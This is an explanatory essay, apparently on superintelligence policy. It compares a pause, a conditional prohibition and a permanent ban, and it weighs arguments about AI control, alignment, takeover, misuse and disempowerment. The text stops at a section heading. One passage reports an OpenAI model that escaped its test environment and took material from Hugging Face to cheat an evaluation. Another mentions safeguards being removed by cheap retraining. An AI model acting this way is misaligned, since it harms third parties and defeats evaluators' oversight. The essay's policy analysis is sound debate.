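# Whether superintelligence should be built at any date, and whether narrower AI tools can take its place

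## What superintelligence and special-purpose AI mean, and how a ban differs from a pause

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. A growing number of companies aim to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists start-ups whose only purpose is to do so, as well as established firms such as Meta and Alibaba.

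People disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Some think it would be unacceptable whether it arrived in five years or fifty, mainly because they expect humanity to lose control of it. Critics usually object that refusing superintelligence also means giving up the cures and other benefits it might bring. Supporters of refusal tend to reply that special-purpose AI, such as a system for medical research, can deliver those benefits without superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it is about definitions, especially what "special-purpose" covers and whether "don't build it" means never or not yet.

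### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). Later definitions differ on how many domains this must include. A press release from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, requires only that the system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, requires it to do so at "all" of them.

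This difference in wording matters because the skills of AI systems are uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A machine that outclassed every living scientist but still miscounted objects would be superintelligent by Hardin's wording but not by the treaty's.

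No superintelligence exists, so any example has to be imaginary. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, starts from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which made a famously inventive 37th move in one match. He describes a superintelligence as a system that would constantly produce insights of that kind in every field and could also act in the physical world.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. This definition leaves open which humans and which tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tests AI models in ten areas of ability, with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. A score of 100% would mean AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in two areas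 and zero in another. Those scores are now out of date, but such uneven results explain why people can disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

Definitions of AGI conflict. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another of the nine comes from the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, on the grounds that breadth is what matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that even the systems of 2025 fail if the standard is a well-educated adult, since that requires parity across the whole range of abilities. People using different definitions can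 therefore honestly disagree about whether the same product is AGI or still years from it.

### Special-purpose systems, general-purpose systems, tools and agents

Developers build special-purpose AI, also known as narrow AI, for a single domain. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, is the most common example in arguments about cures. A general-purpose system learns from broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated tasks. With ChatGPT, for example, the same model can summarise a contract and debug a program.

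The line between them is less clear than the examples suggest. Morris and colleagues class the AlphaFold of 2021 as narrow because it performs one task. Bengio and colleagues reserve "narrow" for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. They list AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose AI alongside chatbots, because biologists can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides.

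Both classifications, by domain and by number of tasks, are defensible. Domain is the more useful test for the dispute about cures, because that dispute is over whether medicine needs a system with great competence far outside medicine. A model that does a dozen different things with molecules doesn't have that competence. But a law that restricted "general-purpose AI" using the definition from Bengio and colleagues would catch some of the systems that supporters of a ban want to keep.

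Another distinction is between tools and agents. A tool answers or computes when someone asks and pursues no goals of its own; a phone app that translates a street sign is one. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. Waymo's driverless taxis are agents, since a passenger names a destination and the car decides how to get there. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and find that they share the idea of a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, without step-by-step direction.

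### Skill, breadth and independence vary separately

AI systems differ on at least three scales: skill (how well a system does its tasks), generality (how many kinds of tasks it can do), and autonomy (how far it acts without a human directing it). People often treat these as a single scale when they call AI more or less "advanced".

Morris and colleagues plot skill and generality on a grid. Skill runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, up to "superhuman", which means better than everyone. Generality has two columns, narrow and general. The chess engine Stockfish is at the top of the narrow column because no human can beat it, but it can only play chess. The chatbots of 2023 were near the bottom of the general column, and superintelligence is at the top. The ratings of particular chatbots are long out of date,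 but the grid is still useful for distinguishing "superhuman" from "superintelligent". However, Erler and Müller note that Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, and they give chess and Go programs as existing examples.

Autonomy needs its own scale. The table gives Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, from 0 to 5, for four systems. They use "efficacy" to mean how much a system can change the world around it.

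| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chatbot that can also operate software) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless taxi) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The Waymo car is narrower than either chatbot but more autonomous. ChatGPT-3.5 is general and largely passive, since it responds only when a person types and affects the world only through that person. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy because it picks and plays its own moves, though those moves affect only the game.

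These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and autonomy is hard to measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (independence from the user) from capability (performance on tests), but notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. The broad pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Someone who promises that "narrow tools" will be enough is promising both that the system will stay within its domain and that it won't act on its own. A Waymo car, for example, stays within its domain but acts on its own.

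Autonomy is also partly a choice. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes independent operation possible but not necessary, so a company could build an AGI and decide not to let it act unsupervised. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes when developers give it memory or access to other software, even if the underlying model stays the same. Someone can therefore turn a passive chatbot into an agent later. On many accounts, the danger comes from systems that are high on all three scales at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, reserves the name AGI for such systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

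In late 2026 the most capable systems are general-purpose, and organisations increasingly run them as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that these systems outscore PhD-level experts on some tests of skills relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that new models have increased the number of security flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold. Skill, generality and autonomy are all rising in the leading products, although they can vary separately.

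### A pause, a conditional prohibition and a permanent ban

"Stop building it" can refer to three different policies.

A pause is a stop with a set or expected end. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites as a call for a six-month pause. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least that long, but did not ask them to stop other AI development. When a pause ends, work resumes without anyone having to prove anything first.

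A conditional prohibition stays in force until stated conditions are met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for this type of prohibition, with no development before there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence.

A permanent ban includes no condition for lifting it. A later government could repeal it, but would not have to do so even if superintelligence were shown to be safe.

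How long a policy lasts doesn't show whether it is a ban or a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would postpone superintelligence for what could be decades, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short national pause from a worldwide moratorium that might last centuries. Both proposals are conditional and would end when researchers had solved the safety problems. Sweeping language doesn't reliably show whether a policy is a ban either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty article under which no party may develop superintelligence "by any means". That phrase rules out every method, but how long the prohibition lasts depends on the treaty's provisions for amendment and exceptions.

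Supporters of the 2025 Statement describe it in incompatible ways. In Hardin's press release, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, introduces the statement by saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's description is closer to the text, but a condition can be so demanding that it has the same effect as a ban.

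### Two meanings of "timing does not matter"

The claim that superintelligence is unacceptable "regardless of timing" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that the verdict doesn't depend on when superintelligence is forecast to arrive. Nielsen takes this view. He grants that sceptics may be right that superintelligence is many decades away, but says this does nothing to remove the concerns if someone eventually builds it. Or the claim may mean that waiting would never make building superintelligence acceptable, however much people learned in the meantime.

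Anyone who thinks building superintelligence would be wrong at every date must also think the forecast of when it will arrive is irrelevant to that judgment. But someone can think the forecast is irrelevant without thinking that building superintelligence would always be wrong. A drug regulator, for example, rejects an untested medicine whether the maker hopes to sell it next spring or in ten years, but will approve it if the trials go well.

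Many opponents of superintelligence seem to want it prohibited only until it can be built safely. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, signed the 2025 Statement while explaining what researchers must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He expects, or at least hopes, to reach it. The actor Stephen Fry also signed, but he calls superintelligence a frontier too far, and by definition a power that humans could neither understand nor control. If that's true by definition, no research could produce the consensus on safety that the Statement asks for, and the prohibition would never be lifted.

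People who say "not yet" also differ about what they are waiting for. Nielsen thinks alignment, the technical project of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, is the wrong thing to wait for, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still give enormous destructive power to whoever commanded it. He wants a form of governance that hardly exists today. A signatory of the Statement, writing in *The perpetual technological cage*, asks for global consensus, because otherwise everyone would share the risk but only some would share the gains.

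The weaker claim, that the forecast date is irrelevant, needs qualifying because a later arrival leaves more time for safety research and for building institutions. A distant date is therefore some evidence that the conditions will hold by then, but it doesn't remove the need to check whether they do.

### How the argument runs

The case against building superintelligence starts from the risk of losing control of it. Amadori and colleagues use the term "extinction doctrine" for the view that humanity will probably be unable to control superintelligent systems, and will die out or permanently lose its say over the future. Even people who are unsure of this have reason to worry. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and few people would board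 a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

But a long prohibition would also let people keep dying every year of diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. If that harm is large enough, a person could accept everything in the previous paragraph and still want to build superintelligence, or at least to build it sooner.

The argument that narrower tools are enough matters so much because, if correct, it removes the trade-off between lives lost to delay and lives put at risk by building superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both made versions of it in Hardin's press release, saying that controllable AI tools can cure diseases and solve practical problems, so superintelligence is unnecessary. If they're right, we give up little by refusing to build it, and nobody has to settle whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 1% before deciding.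 If they're wrong, the decision still requires weighing the lives on each side.

Whether they're right depends partly on what such tools can find, and partly on whether they remain special-purpose tools. Medical research draws on chemistry, statistics, planning and a lot of reading, and a system that became excellent at all of these might no longer be special-purpose in any useful sense. Or it might stay within medicine but start choosing and running its own experiments, much as the Waymo car chooses its own route. It would then be a narrow agent rather than a tool, though it might be quite safe.

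## Arguments that superintelligence should not be built at any date

People who would refuse superintelligence whenever it became possible give at least six reasons, which differ in how long they would justify a ban. A reason based on an unsolved engineering problem holds only until engineers solve it, while one based on a mathematical impossibility holds permanently. Campaigners often use several of the arguments at once, which obscures this difference, and some of the best-known opponents of superintelligence want it eventually.

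### Control is impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called for a permanent ban on superintelligence in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), saying that a pause was not enough. He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a single mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever tried to hack it. He is known for putting the odds of extinction above 99%. By his own account, the figure expresses his view that safe superintelligence is impossible, much as anyone would answer "zero" if asked for their odds of building a perpetual motion machine, and is not a forecast based on evidence about particular models.

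His argument has two premises. The first is that a superintelligence could kill everyone, so only perfect and permanent control would be enough. The second is that nobody can have such control over a system smarter than all of humanity. If both are true, nobody should ever build one.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, supports the second premise partly with a dilemma. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over where it's safe. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from exercise. The passenger makes fewer of the decisions as the car's understanding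 increases. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because literal obedience exposes everyone to bad orders and full delegation puts the machine in charge.

Most people would accept a compromise, though, such as a car that pulls over on the shoulder, which is fairly safe and fairly obedient. Yampolskiy replies that this is not enough when everyone's life is at stake, which brings the argument back to his first premise.

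The rest of his support is mathematical. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the central result, which follows from Rice's theorem in computer science. Suppose someone had a verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI system and always reports correctly whether all of that system's outputs will be acceptable. A programmer could then write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and produces an unacceptable output if the verifier passes it, but only acceptable outputs if the verifier fails it. The verifier would be wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

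This rules out a test that works on every possible system, but leaves open whether engineers can build particular systems and prove them safe. Yampolskiy accepts that they can in easy cases, and describes a simple noughts-and-crosses program as fully controllable. Melo and colleagues propose a more general design, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the AI always finishes its computation, no rejected output can get out.

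Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their design still requires someone to write the judge, which means stating in code what humans find acceptable. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. If a programmer runs the model in a loop as an agent, it may never halt, and approving each step doesn't amount to approving the whole plan. They suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which would somewhat limit what it can do. Checking every possible input instead is infeasible, since a 1,000-bit input has 2^1000 possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

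The impossibility results are narrower than Yampolskiy's interviews suggest. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he co-wrote, reports that the proof that control is impossible covers only explicit control and relies on self-contradictory commands, such as an order to disobey. It calls for more research on implicit, aligned and delegated control, which are the kinds anyone would want from a superintelligence. The Scientific American opinion essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* nevertheless cites Yampolskiy's work to state flatly that the control problem has no solution. Yampolskiy is more careful when pressed, and told Info-Tech that one of his proofs might contain a mistake.

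The best general objection to the claim that friendly AI is impossible comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another opponent of superintelligence, and Yampolskiy quotes it at length. Yudkowsky argued years ago that the claim covers every mind anyone could ever design, so one counterexample would refute it. He added that humans are minds too, and some of them are nice.

The premise that control must be perfect is also too strong. Humanity already lives with some risk of extinction, including from asteroids and nuclear war, and nobody thinks that only zero risk is tolerable. Once we accept any risk above zero, proving that perfect control is impossible isn't enough to rule out superintelligence, because very good control might be enough. Yampolskiy has a fair point about the burden of proof, because when he wrote in 2020 he could find no rigorous argument that control was possible. But that is a reason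 to delay building superintelligence, rather than never to build it.

### Control is unsolved, and current methods will not solve it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach a similar policy without claiming that control is impossible. Soares gave the core of the reasoning in an earlier interview on The Great Simplification (2025). Written out, it runs roughly like this:

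1. As developers make AI systems more powerful, the systems come to pursue objectives that nobody intended.
2. Most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and humans couldn't survive most transformations.
3. AI systems that thought 10,000 times faster than people, copied themselves and built their own infrastructure could carry out such a transformation.
4. So if anyone builds such systems with anything like today's methods, the most likely result is that humanity dies.

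Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, gives a reason to believe the first step in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that engineers grow AI systems from huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, so even the developers can't say how a finished system works. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models.

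All of this is compatible with building superintelligence later. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives "this decade", a claim about what people know now. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares go further, saying they would "consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky adds that he spent several years trying to create AI as fast as possible, until he realised that alignment wouldn't happen automatically. Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since people can take the time to build superintelligence properly and use narrower AI in medicine in the meantime.

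The two best-known advocates of stopping think it would be wrong to build superintelligence while nobody knows how to align it, but they reject the claim that it would be wrong at every date. Yudkowsky has said, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point.

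Miotti's June article sets no condition for lifting the prohibition it proposes. However, his reason for the prohibition is that no technical solution is "in sight", which could change. Three months later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to the June article in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He denies that AI systems have any goals beyond their instructions, and says that a superintelligence would just wait for input. His example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. The model worked out that material held by Hugging Face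 might help it cheat the evaluation, and took it. It then finished its task and reported the results, rather than pursuing plans of its own.

Kaplan is right about that, but Soares's first premise doesn't depend on a machine wanting freedom. OpenAI presumably wanted to measure the model's skill, but the model sought a good result by stealing from a third party, which is a small example of a system pursuing something its makers didn't intend.

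Progress in alignment is a better reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Nielsen credits this technique with making ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which were often offensive. Some researchers expect such progress to continue. Yampolskiy's paper quotes one, Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment (in a narrow sense) at about 80% after allowing for the views of more pessimistic colleagues. He reasoned that designers have complete freedom over how an AI system works inside, and that only one approach has to work.

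The disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Human feedback works when a person can tell whether an answer is good, but a superintelligence would produce plans that no person could check. Optimists expect to find and fix the problems in systems too weak to do much harm. Yampolskiy expects the first dangerous failure to come during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release the system. No superintelligence exists to test either view. If the optimists turned out to be right, Yudkowsky and Soares would have no remaining objection of this kind.

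### Even an obedient superintelligence would make ruinous technologies easy to find

Nielsen thinks alignment is the wrong thing to wait for, because superintelligence would be dangerous even if it did exactly what its users asked. His argument has three premises. The first is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that nature may allow some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". The second is that superintelligence would speed up science so much that people would find these recipes sooner, and with far less skill than they need today. The third is that safeguards on individual systems won't hold.

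Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen's evidence that one might exist is that people have already come uncomfortably close to some candidates. Researchers in the 2000s accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every mouse vaccinated against the disease. Biologists were working towards "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, until many of them concluded that immune systems might not recognise such organisms and publicly gave up the work.

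There are also plenty of people who would use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. The cult had the intent and the money, but the main thing it lacked was competence, which a superintelligence could supply.

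Nielsen supports the claim about safeguards by contrasting two goals for AI. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a single clear target, while the meaning of "refuse dangerous requests" depends on where each company, army or open-source group draws the line. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave much more help with pandemic agents.

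The usual reply is that AI would help defenders too. Kaplan asks why anyone would ban a technology that could design a deadly virus if it could also produce a vaccine against all such viruses. Nielsen takes this reply seriously and adds that, with a superintelligence's help, governments could also control the equipment for making DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences and assign intelligence agencies to the problem. Societies have usually dealt with new technologies this way, solving problems as they came up, and this has mostly worked.

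This approach assumes that dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond, which he doubts. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Defence may also be harder than attack, because a vaccine has to be delivered to billions of people, while a virus spreads on its own.

Nielsen's mirror-bacteria example partly supports his critics, because the researchers saw the danger early and stopped, as the critics say people will. But the researchers could stop because only a few laboratories had the skills, and Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove that protection.

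Nielsen doesn't say that superintelligence should never be built. He argues for better governance and for defensive technology developed outside the AI companies, and he admits that he can't see a complete path to safety. He also considers the objection that anyone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power, would have predicted ruin, but societies instead developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. He answers that it would be foolish to assume governance will improve fast enough this time. His argument therefore supports delaying superintelligence, possibly for a very long time. He also concedes that his worry is about scientific power in general, so it applies to some degree to a specialised biology model as well.

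### People would lose their power and their purpose

A society could also lose control of its future even if no AI system misbehaves and no one builds a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in part because they depend on people. A state that needs its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers can't neglect them completely. Even brutal regimes have needed human cooperation, and they have tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI systems take over the work, the fighting and the making of culture, that dependence ends. Institutions could then gradually stop serving human interests, until people could no longer influence them or perhaps even feed themselves.

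This becomes an argument for a ban only if one also assumes that nobody could stop the drift once the systems were in place. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, makes that argument. He says that extinction could come suddenly or through gradual disempowerment and may be more likely than not, and he calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (Krueger, 2026).

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. That is a reasonable criticism of forecasts, but it matters less here, because anyone asking whether to build superintelligence already assumes that AI will progress far enough to make it possible.

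A stronger reply is that societies already look after many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners and severely disabled people keep their rights and incomes in most rich countries. But those states still depend on other people, many of whom have relatives in these groups or expect to grow old themselves, and nobody has seen what happens when a state depends on none of its citizens.

Loss of purpose is a weaker argument against building superintelligence. Even Yampolskiy, who calls it "ikigai risk" after the Japanese word for a reason to live, isn't very worried about it. He notes that retired people manage to fill their time without having to work.

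The disempowerment argument would no longer apply if people could design institutions that stayed accountable to humans even after they stopped depending on humans. Until then, it supports delaying superintelligence rather than banning it permanently. AI systems that only matched people at most jobs could also cause disempowerment, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave much of the problem in place.

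### Nobody has agreed to the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a moral argument that doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI works. They argue that building superintelligence exposes everyone on Earth to a serious risk of death, and that this is wrong without people's agreement, which nobody has asked for. As far as they know, no one has asked the sick and dying, who are supposed to gain the most, whether they would put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure, and no one has asked the families either.

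Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he describes the public support that the statement requires as consent, so he treats it as something people could eventually give.

Whether people could consent to superintelligence depends on how many of them have to agree. If everyone must, it could never be built, because eight billion people won't all agree on anything. But that standard would also forbid much of ordinary life. Kaplan points out that road accidents kill over a million people worldwide every year and that societies accept this because driving is useful. Societies don't ask each pedestrian for consent; they settle such matters through laws that people can vote to change. Under that standard, the argument supports not building superintelligence yet, rather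 than never building it.

The comparison with cars is limited because a country can accept a certain number of road deaths without involving its neighbours, and can change its mind later. A superintelligence built in one country would put every other country at risk, perhaps irreversibly, so a national vote wouldn't be enough to justify building it. Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence to risky surgery, discussed in the next section, also leaves out the consent that a surgeon gets from the patient before operating.

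Refusing to build superintelligence also has victims who haven't consented, such as people who die of a disease it would have cured. The usual response is that imposing a new danger on someone is worse than failing to rescue them, and many people judge ordinary cases that way. It's less clear that this distinction can outweigh very large numbers of deaths. The consent argument is therefore strongest when the risk is high and the benefits are available by other means.

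### General intelligence endangers the species that has it

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence is itself dangerous, because a mind that can solve problems of every kind can change its surroundings in ways it can't fully predict. Humans, the only species known to have such a mind, have existed for about 300,000 years and have already produced several ways to destroy themselves, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. On this view, an artificial general intelligence would pose the same danger even if it were perfectly aligned, so those who want to build one should have to show that the risks are manageable.

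Klotz cites evidence from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years, and cyanobacteria for billions, without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid killed most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to have small bodies and flexible diets, and big brains don't appear among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a 2016 study that found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed more slowly.

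These comparisons are less damning than they look because "horseshoe crabs" and "cyanobacteria" are whole groups of species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species. It would be fairer to compare one species of horseshoe crab with humans, or all horseshoe crabs with all primates, which have existed for tens of millions of years. Klotz does acknowledge another bias, that we notice the simple lineages that survived and forget the many that died out.

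The best objection, which Klotz also calls the most compelling, is that only an intelligent species can prevent its own extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Kaplan makes the same point about AI. He expects it to help with asteroids, climate change and failing supply chains, so holding it back might deprive humanity of the tools it needs to survive. Klotz answers that no species has yet saved itself this way, and that humans have so far created such dangers faster than they have learned to manage them.

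Klotz has the stronger argument about natural disasters, which are too rare on the timescale of a human lifetime to justify much hurry. The dangers that people have created are more pressing, and a world without superintelligence would still face them. Whether superintelligence would reduce those dangers or add to them is the same question about attack and defence that Nielsen raised, and we can't answer it from evolutionary history.

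Klotz also worries about the AI systems themselves. If they turned out to be conscious, their makers would owe them something like what parents owe children, and it might be wrong to create beings whose defining trait puts them in danger. This separate reason for caution depends on an unsettled question about machine consciousness. In any case, Klotz says that the argument doesn't entail a prohibition. It shifts the burden of proof to the builders, which makes it the mildest of the six arguments, even though its premise sounds like a reason never to build superintelligence.

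### Is superintelligence a coherent idea, and is it close?

Some critics reject all of these arguments because they think superintelligence is too vague or too distant to be worth refusing. Kaplan says that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and comes in many forms, so there is no single scale on which a machine could pass humans. He also expects self-improvement to run into limits. A programmer can keep making a web browser faster, but it will never fetch a page before someone asks for it.

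Both points are true, but neither weakens the case for refusal much. Nothing suggests that the limit on useful problem-solving is anywhere near human ability, and people can recognise a dangerous skill without ranking minds on one scale. Miotti reports that, according to the general in charge of the National Security Agency, Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of the US government's classified systems within hours. Kaplan suspects that publicity has inflated some claims about the model's feats, but people can check them without a theory of intelligence. His complaint is a stronger objection to laws, which need a definition that a court can apply.

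James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that superintelligence is far off. He observes that since the middle of the twentieth century people have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks these promises persist because they serve the companies that make them, by drawing attention away from present harms such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers.

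Repeated failed forecasts are a reason to distrust exact dates, but the latest systems are plainly closer to human ability than those of the 1960s. Superintelligence could also be unsafe even if it arrived late. O'Sullivan makes a fair point about priorities in raising present harms, but governments can regulate warehouses and superintelligence at the same time.

### The claim that someone will build it anyway

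Unlike the other objections, the inevitability objection is open to someone who accepts every argument for refusal. The objection is that if superintelligence is coming regardless, a country or company that refuses to build it only ensures that someone else builds it first.

Despite his doubts about superintelligence, O'Sullivan sharply criticizes the claim that AGI is inevitable. He argues that repeating it makes AGI more likely to be built. Investors put in money because they think AGI is near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold off regulating so as not to handicap their own firms. All of them could choose otherwise. He also points out that anyone who accepts that AGI is inevitable stops asking whether it should exist.

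Even if building superintelligence is a choice, it may not be one that anyone can make alone. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that stopping is easy because it only requires not doing something, but he also said it is hard because each laboratory reasons that if it stops, its rivals will replace it and nothing will change. He therefore wants the United States and China to press all the leading laboratories to stop together. He thinks self-interest could persuade both governments, because a leader who builds something more capable than all of humanity won't be in charge for long.

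Miotti gives the most concrete reason to think countries could enforce such an agreement. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. The lithography machines needed to make them come from one Dutch company, ASML, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the leading chips. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible in satellite images. Kaplan objects that these images can't show whether a data centre is training an AI or streaming films. This is a real weakness of satellite monitoring, but it doesn't affect controls on chips.

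Miotti acknowledges that his plan has a time limit. As algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, the resources needed to build superintelligence could shrink within a few years to a level nobody can monitor. If he's right, superintelligence isn't inevitable today but may become so, which is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban.

He also overstates his historical precedent. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as he says, but several countries went on to build them, and refusing superintelligence would mean not building the first one. Human reproductive cloning is a closer precedent, since many countries banned it and no one is known to have done it, though there was never much money or military power to be gained from it. Restraint therefore seems possible, but easiest when the forbidden thing isn't very valuable.

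### What would have to change for each argument to lapse

The table sorts the arguments by the development that would defeat them.

| Argument | What would make it lapse | "Never" or "not yet"? |
|---|---|---|
| Control is impossible | A flaw in the proofs, a design that escapes them, or acceptance of a small remaining risk | Never, if both premises hold |
| Control is unsolved | A method of alignment that people have good reason to trust on systems smarter than they are | Not yet |
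| Ruinous technologies become easy to find | Defences and governance that can keep pace with new weapons | Not yet, perhaps for a very long time |
| People lose power and purpose | Institutions that go on serving people they no longer need | Not yet |
| Nobody has consented | Agreement through a fair process that covers everyone at risk | Not yet, or never if agreement must be unanimous |
| General intelligence is self-undermining | Good evidence that it can reduce such dangers faster than it creates them | Neither; it shifts the burden of proof |

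Only the first two depend mainly on technical research into control. A breakthrough in alignment would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares on their main point, but it would not address Nielsen's worry and might make it more urgent, because companies would then have a safer product to sell and more reason to hurry. People who now campaign together for a prohibition could then disagree about whether it was still needed.

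The 2025 Statement allows that disagreement because its safety condition has two possible meanings. If "safe" means only that the system does what its makers intend, the Statement's conditions cover the control problem and consent. They cover weapons and disempowerment only if "safe" also includes what people and institutions would do with such a system, and alignment researchers have no special expertise in that.

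## Models that weigh the lives lost by waiting against the risk of building

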